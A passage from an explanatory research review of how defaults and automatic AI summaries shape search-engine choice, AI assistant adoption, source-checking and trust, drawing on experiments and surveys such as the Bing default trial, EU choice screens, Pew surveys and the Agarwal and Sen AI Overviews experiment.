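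Of the people who chose to keep Bing after the trial, 57% said they had got accustomed to it. Whether they discovered that Bing was good or just got used to it hardly affects the researchers' predictions about market share. The difference matters a good deal for reliance on an AI assistant, because people can get used to an assistant without learning how often it is wrong.

### How far the experiment reaches

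Participants were younger than American adults overall (36 on average, compared with 48) and more likely to have a college degree (58%, compared with 33%). Reweighting the sample by age, income and education changed the model's main conclusions little. But all the participants take surveys for money, so they may be unusually willing to change search engines for a dollar, and reweighting can't correct for that. The experiment also excluded people who regularly used more than one browser on their computer.

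Participants had to change the default by hand, so everyone in the Default Change group knew about the change and had agreed to it. If a software update changed the default, more people could fail to notice. The update could also annoy people who would have accepted the change for $10.

The authors have ties to both Microsoft and Google. Three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied the Bing search records, but the researchers state in an article for ProMarket that it had no right to review the paper. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which left them less room to pick convenient results. The findings don't obviously favour either company, since people underrate Bing but most still prefer Google after trying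 Bing.

The experiment's most important limit is that it covered only desktop computers. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer argue in *Competition by Design* (2026) that desktop results probably don't carry over to phones, where most searches take place. They describe an experiment that automatically changes iPhone users' default, but they had no results to report. For phones, the best evidence so far comes from government interventions against Google's defaults.

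### Choice screens on phones

A choice screen prompts phone or browser users to choose a search engine. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) studied interventions in the European Economic Area (EEA), Russia and Turkey by comparing these places with other countries. They estimate that the interventions reduced Google's market share by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

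The interventions had the same target but differed in most other ways, as the working paper by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) explains. In the EEA, Google put a choice screen on new Android devices from March 2020, so people who kept their old phones didn't see it. At first, the screen listed Google and three rivals that had won their places at auction. In Russia, a choice screen appeared on both new and existing Android devices in 2017, and it listed only Google and two Russian companies, Yandex and Mail.ru. Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could pick another default.

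The EEA result resembles the Active Choice group, where hardly anyone switched. An active choice can have a large effect when people already know and like one of the alternatives, as in Russia, where many people knew and liked Yandex. This fits the idea that people elsewhere stay with Google more because the alternatives are unfamiliar than because switching takes effort. But the Russian screen also reached far more people, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

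Turkey is closer to the Default Change group. According to the online appendix by Decarolis and colleagues, the phone maker Huawei made Yandex the default search engine on its devices soon after Google revised its contracts. Around the same time, Google removed its shopping comparison service from its Turkish search pages, which could also have led some users to leave.

In September 2021 Google improved its European choice screen. It stopped charging rivals for a place and began listing up to twelve search engines, always including the most popular ones in each country. Decarolis and colleagues found no significant change in Google's market share as a result.

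The EU's Digital Markets Act has required choice screens for search engines and browsers since 2024. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites an analysis in which these screens reduced the market shares of Google Search and of Chrome by less than 2%. The California Lawyers Association reports that the US judge in the Google case declined to order choice screens, noting that Europe's had not changed competition.

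The same law looks far more effective for a small rival. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared use of the Firefox browser in EU countries with use elsewhere. From 15 months after the choice screens arrived, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. The two findings don't conflict, because a browser with few users can double its user base while the market leader loses only a small share of its own.

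The gap between Apple and Android devices probably has more to do with who saw the screen than with what people wanted. Apple showed it to existing users, and later again to those who still had Safari as their default, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. Placement can also continue to favour the old default after someone has picked another browser. On Android, Chrome's icon usually stayed in the row at the bottom of the home screen, whereas the later version of Apple's screen put the newly chosen browser in Safari's place.

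Akesson and colleagues had data only on Firefox, so they couldn't see which browsers lost users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the authors. The results concern browsers, which may be easier to switch than search engines. But they still give reason not to judge an active choice by its effect on the whole market when only some people have had to choose.

### Adding an AI answer to a familiar search engine

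Moving from Google to Bing means replacing one search engine with another, but Google users can get AI Overviews without replacing anything. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) describes AI Overviews as integrated into general search. In January 2026, the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, proposed choice screens that would let people pick between search services. The proposals treat AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google's search, so someone who chose Google on the screen would also get its AI answers.

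Most people prefer Google enough that they won't switch to Bing even when they have to choose between them. This preference also makes people who dislike AI Overviews less likely to avoid them, since the surest way to do so is to leave Google. Someone who would need to be paid a few dollars every two weeks to use Bing will probably put up with a summary they don't want.

Inattention also matters less, because an AI Overview is visible each time it appears. The estimate that 34% of people are inattentive applies to the choice of a search engine and doesn't measure how many people accept AI answers without thinking.

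The lesson about experience carries over better, though an AI assistant's mistakes may be harder to notice than a search engine's. Allcott and colleagues assume in their main model that two weeks of use is enough to teach people how good a search engine is. That is reasonable for a list of links, because people soon find out whether the links lead to what they wanted, and participants did judge Bing to be worse when its links were in the wrong order. But people may not notice a false statement in a well-written summary unless they check it or something goes wrong, so they could use an AI assistant every day and grow more confident in it without learning how often it makes mistakes.

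## Who ends up using an assistant that was switched on for them?

When a company adds an assistant to a product people already have, some people read its answers, some use it on purpose and many do neither. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 49% said they use chatbots. 44% said they use ChatGPT, which people mostly have to seek out. Fewer said they use Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%) or Meta AI (14%), although all three come built into widely used products.

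The 60% figure suggests that showing summaries automatically exposes more people to them, since searchers don't have to do anything extra to get one. The figures for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI suggest that preinstalling an assistant doesn't get most people to use it.

Pew's question about summaries is easier to answer yes to than its question about chatbots. A person who has skimmed a few summaries can truthfully say they "ever read" them, while a chatbot user must have asked at least one question. Part of the 11-point gap therefore exists because reading is easier than asking, but automatic display works by removing the need to ask. More than 60% of people must see summaries, because some of the 30% who said they don't read them presumably scroll past them. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them.

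The built-in chatbots also seem to have brought in few people who don't use ChatGPT. If 49% of adults use some chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, only about 5% use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so roughly four in five Gemini users must also use ChatGPT. This assumes that people answered consistently. Pew asked everyone the brand questions, so someone who doesn't think of Meta AI inside WhatsApp as a chatbot could have reported using Meta AI but no chatbot.

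Preinstallation may still increase use. Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI all had higher usage than Claude (6%), which people also mostly have to seek out, and Character.ai (3%). Nobody knows how many people would use Gemini or Copilot if they had to install them first. The survey also didn't record how many people had each assistant available, so it can't show what share of them used it.

### Why ChatGPT is ahead

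ChatGPT could be ahead because people think it is better. Its reach among US adults rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026, while rivals spread through other companies' products. Pew changed the question slightly in 2026, so the last increase is less certain. But Pew didn't ask people to compare chatbots, and popularity is weak evidence of quality when most people have tried only one or two.

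ChatGPT also had a head start. It came out in 2022, and many people probably learned what a chatbot was by using it. ChatGPT users may underrate Gemini because they haven't tried it, just as Google users underrated Bing without trying it. If so, ChatGPT's early release gave it the same kind of advantage that Google got from being the default search engine.

Another possibility is that people don't recognise what they are using. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 3% named search engines. Someone who reads AI Overviews may not think to say they use Gemini, even though Google's Gemini models write the summaries. This would make built-in assistants look less widespread than they are. The explanation is less convincing for Copilot, which has its own key on most modern Windows keyboards (Barr, 2026, *Microsoft Is Combining Its Copilot AI Into One App*).

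The survey can't separate these explanations. However, failing to recognise an assistant matters more for measuring exposure than for measuring deliberate use. Someone who doesn't know they are reading Gemini's output hasn't decided to use Gemini, but can still believe a false answer from it.

### Do summaries reach people who don't use chatbots?

The table compares the two routes by age. The adult figures for summaries come from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, and those for chatbots come from Gottfried and colleagues. The figures for children come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology. The non-profit asked whether children had ever "used" each kind of AI, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with Pew's.

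| Age | Summaries | Chatbots | Summaries but no chatbot, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 67% | 58% | 9% |
| 13–15 | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| 16–17 | 80% | 77% | 3% |
| 18–29 | 72% | 66% | 6% |
| 30–49 | 68% | 61% | 7% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 42% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 38% | 23% | 15% |

The last column, the first percentage minus the second, is the minimum share of people who read summaries but use no chatbot. The true share is higher if some chatbot users don't read summaries. Among people aged 65 and over, it is between 15% and 38%.

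AI search summaries reach people who don't use chatbots, many of them over 50. Adults under 30 are almost three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot, but less than twice as likely to read summaries. In the oldest group, 30% had heard nothing about AI chatbots, but even they can come across a summary while looking up something like a bus timetable.

Some groups see AI summaries more often than others, even when the summaries appear automatically. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 57% of college graduates in an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults said they came across AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 38% of people with less education. The age gap was wider, with 62% of adults under 30 saying this compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Graduates and younger people may search more, or ask more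 of the questions that trigger a summary. They may also be better at noticing that a summary is AI-written, which would make the difference in exposure look larger than it is.

Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. The people who rely most on AI summaries seem to come from similar groups. Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reports that young people, workers and high earners were the most likely to read only the summary when they search. Summaries have brought AI answers to more kinds of people, but those who rely on them most may still be people who would have used AI anyway.

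### Why people avoid chatbots

Pew asked 2,502 people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. The table gives the percentage who called each one a major or a minor reason.

| Reason | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
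| Others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

An automatic summary removes the fourth obstacle because reading it takes no skill beyond searching. It also reaches people who avoid chatbots for the other reasons, without addressing those reasons. Three quarters of non-users avoid chatbots at least partly because they don't trust the answers, yet at least a fifth of non-users read AI summaries. Gottfried and colleagues don't report how much these two groups overlap. Some people may distrust chatbots but trust a summary on Google, perhaps because it shows its sources or because they don't associate it with chatbots.

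About two thirds of non-users think they are unlikely to try a chatbot within a year. For many of them, search may remain the main place where they see AI answers. News is a good example. In another Pew survey, only 1% of Americans said they turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, but Pew noted that people who turn to search engines might still see AI summaries, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*

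### Children and teenagers

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Three quarters had used AI search summaries and 67% had used chatbots. But when asked which AI they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product, a category that included the summaries.

Parents and schools can switch off Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not its AI Overviews summaries or AI Mode, as Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains. The summaries have no age limit of their own and can appear on school laptops. Among children who use AI, 44% do so on a school computer or tablet, rising to 47% among those aged 9 to 12. Only half of all the children surveyed had heard from a teacher or their school how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

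Common Sense Media also tested the search features AI Overviews and AI Mode with accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. For each feature, it identified 214 prompts that called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral, such as statements about suicide or an eating disorder. AI Overviews, which appears automatically, provided a suitable resource in 58% of cases, compared with 77% for AI Mode, which children have to click to reach.

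The prompts weren't a sample of what children search for, so these percentages don't measure how often the features fail in ordinary use. Google has also told Common Sense Media that it made changes to address some of the prompts. But the comparison between the two features still suggests that Google already had a safer way to answer and had put it one click further away.

### What employees do with a Copilot licence

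At work, an employer can give an assistant to staff who never asked for it. In trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, firms allocated licences at random. This matters because people who ask for a licence are probably keener to use the assistant than their colleagues.

On average, 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in a given week, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which seems to draw on the same trials, followed individual workers over time and found that use peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access, then fell modestly. The median worker used Copilot in 39% of weeks. Only 1.6% used it every week, and 10% never used it.

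Switching the assistant on led many people to use it who otherwise would not have, but in most weeks the majority did not use it. Unlike default pension enrolment, an assistant licence has little effect on an employee who takes no action.

Average use of Copilot ranged from 9% at one firm to 75% at another. All these workers had a licence, so access doesn't explain the difference. Some firms probably trained their staff or changed how managers worked, and some had more jobs that suited the product. People also tended to use Copilot in the apps where they already spent their time. Use was highest in Teams and lower in Word, partly because some employees rarely opened Word.

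These results may not apply to every workplace. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which were very large and mostly multinational. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trials because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a Copilot licence. The results may therefore understate use among these workers.

Use may also have grown since then. TechCrunch's *Microsoft says it has over 20M paid Copilot users* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2026 that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the same level as Outlook. If engagement means the share of licensed staff who use Copilot each week, that would be a large increase on 38%. But it could also mean how often each active user opens Copilot, which can rise without any new users.

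### Choosing ChatGPT without choosing a model

Even people who seek out ChatGPT get a default, because its maker, OpenAI, decides which model answers unless they change it. Before August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, generally had to select one. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with an automatic router. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says a fast model answers most questions and a reasoning model takes the harder ones.

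Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures on daily use of reasoning models (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share of people using one each day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Willison, a software developer, took the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the menu to switch to a better model.

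The low figures don't prove that people overlooked the reasoning models, because a fast model is good enough for many questions and a slower one makes people wait. We also can't attribute the whole increase to the router, because GPT-5 was new and some people may have selected its reasoning model out of curiosity. But on a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers had not used a reasoning model, even though they were paying for ChatGPT.

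In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasises that most users don't want to wait. If routing caused most of the August increase, removing it probably undid much of that increase for free users.

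OpenAI replaced the default model again in May 2026, when it began giving all users GPT-5.5 Instant, which it described as more accurate and more personalised. Paying users could keep the previous model for three months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) suggests the changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. OpenAI has since moved Free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna, and they can't select GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its help page. A person can therefore choose to use ChatGPT and still have little say in how accurate its answers are.

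### What company user counts include

Microsoft mainly reports paid seats, or licences that customers have bought. In January 2026 it had 15 million for Microsoft 365 Copilot, enough for about 3% of the 450 million people with commercial Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, points out that these figures leave out consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat without a Copilot licence. By July the number of seats had passed 30 million, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026).

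A seat is easily mistaken for a user. TechCrunch's headline on the April figure of 20 million refers to "paid Copilot users", and Barr calls them "enterprise customers", which would normally mean companies. The workplace trials show how much the definition matters. Of every 100 employees with a licence, Microsoft could count:

- 100 paid seats
- 90 people who have ever used Copilot
- 55 users in the busiest week
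- about 40 users in an average week
- one or two people who use it every week

A monthly count would probably fall between 40 and 90, because it includes everyone who used the product at least once that month. Someone who tried Copilot once and disliked it counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

Activity logs have a similar problem. Many of the Copilot events that Microsoft records for administrators are automatic, such as Word summarising a document (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3*, 2026). An employee who opens a long document can therefore add to the Copilot log without asking for anything or reading the summary.

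According to Barr, Google claimed in August 2026 that Gemini had more than 1 billion monthly active users. That figure is compatible with Pew's finding that 24% of American adults use Gemini, since Google counts people worldwide and Pew relied on what people remembered. Neither number measures how many people depend on Gemini or would miss it.

Being shown an AI summary is even weaker evidence that someone has adopted AI. In February 2025, only 21% of 1,167 US adults surveyed by YouGov thought AI summaries should be the default way for search engines to present results (*Should AI-generated search summaries replace traditional search*). A year later, almost three times that share said in Pew's survey that they read them.

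## Do people still check sources when an AI answer comes first?

Most American adults say they read AI search summaries, but surveys can't show what they do next. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that recorded this behavior among 1,065 people in January and February 2026. People visited far fewer outside websites when Google showed an AI Overview. They may have checked sources less, but people also open websites for many other reasons.

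### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, as in the Bing experiment. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The participants installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned them to three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed AI Overviews for 374 and sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. When it removed an Overview, it moved the links up to fill the gap.

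The extension also recorded when Google would have shown a summary to someone in the hidden group, so the researchers could compare similar searches with and without one. Across the first two groups, Google triggered a summary on about 42% of 70,132 searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. The share of searches in which the person opened no outside website rose from 54% to 72%.

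The remaining searches served as a placebo test because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved roughly alike, with 0.66 clicks per search in the hidden group and 0.63 in the other. If the hidden group had simply contained people who tend to click more, a large gap would have appeared here too.

A revised draft from June 2026 gives almost the same results. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it puts the clicks at 0.62 without a summary and 0.37 with one, after Agarwal and Sen excluded some participants, including 19 who rated search results for Google. The revision also covers a swap of the two groups after the first two weeks. About 60% of people had kept the extension. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that people clicked less when they began to see summaries and more when they stopped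 seeing them. People evidently adjust quickly to either change.

The losses came mainly from informational searches, in which people want to find something out. Google produced summaries for 53% of these, compared with 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches related to a purchase or similar task. Removing the summary added 0.26 clicks to the average informational search. The experiment detected no change for the other two kinds, but it included fewer of them and could have missed a modest effect.

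### People didn't miss the summaries

Over 95% of people in the two main groups said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure. The hidden group was as satisfied with Google as the other main group, and both rated the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5.

The summaries may add little for the people who see them, or they may save a few seconds that nobody remembers two weeks later. Agarwal raised the second possibility in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. The survey could detect large differences, though. People in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings on all three questions, and their overall satisfaction was more than a full point lower.

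Many people given AI Mode avoided it. They uninstalled the extension far more often than the others, and some installed rival extensions that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory because the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left. They also counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything raises AI Mode's clicks per search.

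An AI Overview reduced clicks per search by 0.32 among people over 37, the median age, and by 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was 0.28 among people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. Both differences only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, and the researchers looked at five characteristics, so one of the two could easily be due to chance. Gender, race and trust in AI-generated information made no clear difference.

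### Summaries at the top of the page

More than 80% of the summaries appeared at the top of the page, above every link. The table gives the average number of outside clicks per search.

| Type of search | Summary visible | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All searches with an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| No AI Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

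In Agarwal and Sen (2026), *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, summaries at the top account for almost the whole effect. Clicks on the first link fell the most, from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Agarwal and Sen announced that they would compare positions before they collected the data, so they didn't choose the comparison after seeing a striking result.

But Google, not the researchers, chose the positions, and it may put summaries lower on searches where people mostly want a website. The group with hidden summaries shows some sign of this. Even with no summary on the page, people clicked the first link 0.31 times per search where Google would have put the summary lower down, and only 0.23 times where it would have put it at the top, so the searches already differed. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would have to move the same summaries up or down at random.

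Hiding a summary at the top of the page removes an answer but also moves the first link into view, while hiding one lower down leaves the first link where it was. Any large box at the top might reduce clicks on the links, whatever it contained. So we can't tell from the experiment how many people stopped because the summary had answered their question and how many just never scrolled to the links.

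A small study of an academic search engine offers weak evidence that less prominent summaries have less effect on whether people open sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a version that showed only the first four lines of each summary unless they expanded it, which they rarely did. They clicked 3.8 results on average, compared with 4.7 without summaries. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few people, the study could also have missed a real drop of that size.

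### Ten fewer visits per 100 searches

The 38% figure applies only to searches with a summary. For all searches, the calculation is:

lost visits per 100 searches = 42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 10

Of every 100 searches, 42 trigger a summary. The revised figures also give about ten fewer outside visits per 100 searches. Counting each person's clicks over the whole two weeks gives another estimate. Among the 713 people in the two main groups who stayed active throughout, those with summaries made about 98 searches each and 7.6 fewer outside visits than the other group from searches that triggered a summary. That is closer to eight fewer visits per 100 searches, but the margin of error easily includes ten.

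People didn't measurably make up for this by searching more, even though each search had become quicker. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of about 10%.

If Google shows summaries on more searches, their total effect will grow even if each summary has the same effect as before. It may not grow in proportion, because Google presumably started with the searches that summaries answer best.

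### What browsing records and Wikipedia add

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in observational data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. For Pew Research Center, they analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, when about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with an AI Overview (26%, compared with 16%).

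Longer searches and questions are more likely to trigger a summary, and people might click less on those anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, and the differences remained. But they didn't adjust for many other factors, such as whether the question had a one-line answer, so they don't claim that the summaries caused the differences. The later experiment makes it much more likely that the summaries did.

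The drop was similar in the two studies. Pew found 47% fewer visits with a click, and in the experiment the share of searches with any outside click fell by 39%, from 46% to 28%. But people in the experiment clicked more overall, opening an outside website in about half of their searches without a summary, more than three times Pew's 15%. Part of the reason may be that Chapekis and colleagues had to reconstruct the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the reconstructed page. Because Google's results change, this method must have missed some clicks and put some searches in the wrong category. According to PPC Land, Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed and its set of searches skewed.

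Wikipedia offers a view from the receiving end. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google launched AI Overviews across the US in May 2024. Their model is:

expected visits = exp(a + m + β × E)

Here a is how popular an article normally is in that language, m is the effect of anything that affected both languages in a given month, and E is 1 for English articles from May 2024 and 0 otherwise. The percentage change is 100 × (exp(β) − 1). With German as the comparison, β was −0.0561, a fall of 5.45%. With French, the fall was 4.82%.

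The 5% and 38% declines measure different things. The experiment measured the change in clicks on searches that would trigger a summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the change in all English search visits when Google switched the feature on for a country, including visits from people elsewhere and from searches that never triggered a summary. If summaries appeared on 18% of searches and cut clicks by 38% each time, total visits would fall by only about 7%, even if every reader lived in the US.

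The direction of the effect on Wikipedia is more certain than its size, because the estimate depends heavily on the comparison. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, compared all page views in English with those in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and put the fall at about 15%. A newer comparison of search visits with Japanese alone gives 16.5%. German and French are probably better matches for English, but readers of each edition may have changed their habits for reasons unrelated to Google.

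### Is a click a check?

Fewer clicks mean less checking only if people would have clicked in order to check. Without an AI summary, a person who wants to know when a museum opens has to click a link, unless the results page shows the answer. That click gets them their first answer, so they have nothing to compare it with. With a summary, they already have an answer, and clicking through to the museum's website would be a way to check it.

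In the experiment, searches with at least one outside click averaged about 1.3 such clicks with the summary hidden (0.61 ÷ 0.46) and 1.4 with it visible (0.38 ÷ 0.28). This suggests that people in both groups seldom compared several websites, so the AI Overview seems usually to have replaced reading one website. Whether that leaves people worse informed depends on which website they would have read and how often the summary is wrong.

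Clicking a source that the summary cites is closer to checking the answer, but people rarely do it. Chapekis and colleagues recorded such clicks on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, although they tracked only the first three sources. Agarwal and Sen report that these links received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Even these clicks may come from people who believe the summary and want to read more. People can also check without clicking, by reading the text under the links or by searching again in different words.

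The time people spent on websites doesn't settle the question either. Google has said that its summaries mostly eliminate "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and immediately leaves. In the revised draft, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds whether or not Google had shown a summary, and roughly four in ten clicks led back to the results page. That counts against Google's explanation. But someone who opens a page to confirm a date might also leave within ten seconds, so a short visit can still be useful.

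None of these click studies measured whether people ended up with correct answers. Agarwal and Sen planned to record clicks, scrolling, time and opinions, but had no list of correct answers to check people's beliefs against. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because people can be satisfied with a false summary.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

An experiment with set questions can measure both whether people check an AI's answers and how accurate their own answers are. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the six chatbot answers each person saw were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and people could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

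Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 did so for none. The other 54 checked some answers but not others. Yet when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking selectively, for example when an answer sounded wrong.

People were no more likely to visit an outside website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject correct answers. Those who checked rarely used the links in the chatbot's answers, which accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited.

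People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to consult other websites. Trust may make people check less, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so someone who had checked six answers and found three wrong may have lost trust in chatbots as a result.

Checking the web didn't make people more accurate overall, probably in large part because of the questions chosen. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and they used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, in India, but the chatbot could answer "the mosquito". Many websites name the mosquito as the deadliest animal, so a quick search could seem to confirm the mistake. Checking should work better for errors that aren't repeated elsewhere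 on the web, such as a summary that mixes up two people.

People who also consulted other AI tools answered more accurately. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. People who consult several AI tools may be more accurate anyway, so this finding doesn't show that asking a second chatbot fixes the first one's mistakes.

People probably check sources less in everyday life than they did in this study. The participants had a search button in front of them, earned a small bonus for each correct answer and knew that an extension was tracking them. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it may also have excluded some of the most trusting users.

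Other studies of chatbots suggest that checking is less common when nothing prompts it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over a reference about 22% of the time and clicked one about 12% of the time, more than users of the other chatbots. They were still generally satisfied with the answers. One user quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) checks links when using the information "for a consequential task", while another complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

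Yazan and colleagues showed everyone the chatbot's answer, so their experiment doesn't measure how much people would have checked other sources without it. They describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) that included a group without AI. On medical questions, people with access to an AI answer checked other sources less and gave fewer correct answers than people without it. Among those with access, people who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with the AI and did better.

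## Does a built-in answer change what people believe and trust?

People who read an AI summary without opening another page may still not believe it. In August 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come across AI summaries in search results how much they trusted the information. Just over half (53%) had at least some trust in it, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. One in five called the summaries extremely or very useful, and another 52% called them somewhat useful. High earners trusted the summaries more than low earners did (63% to 50%), while Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

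A year later, 58% had at least some trust, according to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that covered Pew's new survey. Exposure grew faster than trust. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults now say they see the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45%, though some may have become better at noticing them.

The share of adults who had seen a summary, at least rarely, rose from 74% to 83%. If Pew asked all of them the trust question, these figures imply that the share of all adults with at least some trust in AI summaries rose from roughly 39% to 48%. About half of that increase came from more people having seen a summary. Showing summaries to more people can therefore increase the number who trust AI answers, even if the average viewer does not become more trusting.

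Results from other countries are similar. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the previous week, 54% had seen an AI answer to one of their searches. Of those who had, 50% trusted such answers and 20% distrusted them. Britons were the most doubtful, as 40% trusted the answers and 32% distrusted them.

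People who trusted the answers mostly mentioned speed and convenience, or said that AI draws on a vast amount of information. Many added that they check answers about health or politics elsewhere. People may overstate how much they check, however. A third said they always or often click the links in AI answers, but such clicks were rare in Pew's browsing records.

Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they regularly click the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The opposite should be true if people clicked mainly because they doubted the answer. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may click to learn more, or may come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match them.

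### Why users' trust is a poor guide

Trust is very different when people have to seek out the AI themselves. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people across dozens of countries trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't.

People who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, and people who try one and find it unreliable may stop. Both effects would produce a large gap in trust between users and non-users, even if using a chatbot made nobody trust it more. Such a gap therefore doesn't show that using a chatbot increases trust, or that building one into every phone would spread that trust.

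Suppose 11 out of 100 people use a chatbot for news. Five of those 11 trust it, as do 15 of the other 89. These numbers roughly match the survey's percentages. Now a phone maker puts chatbot news in front of all 100, and nobody changes their mind about whether to trust it. Trust among the people who see chatbot news drops from about 45% to 20%, because the audience now includes the people who had stayed away. A company that compared its users before and after the change would wrongly conclude that the new placement had reduced trust.

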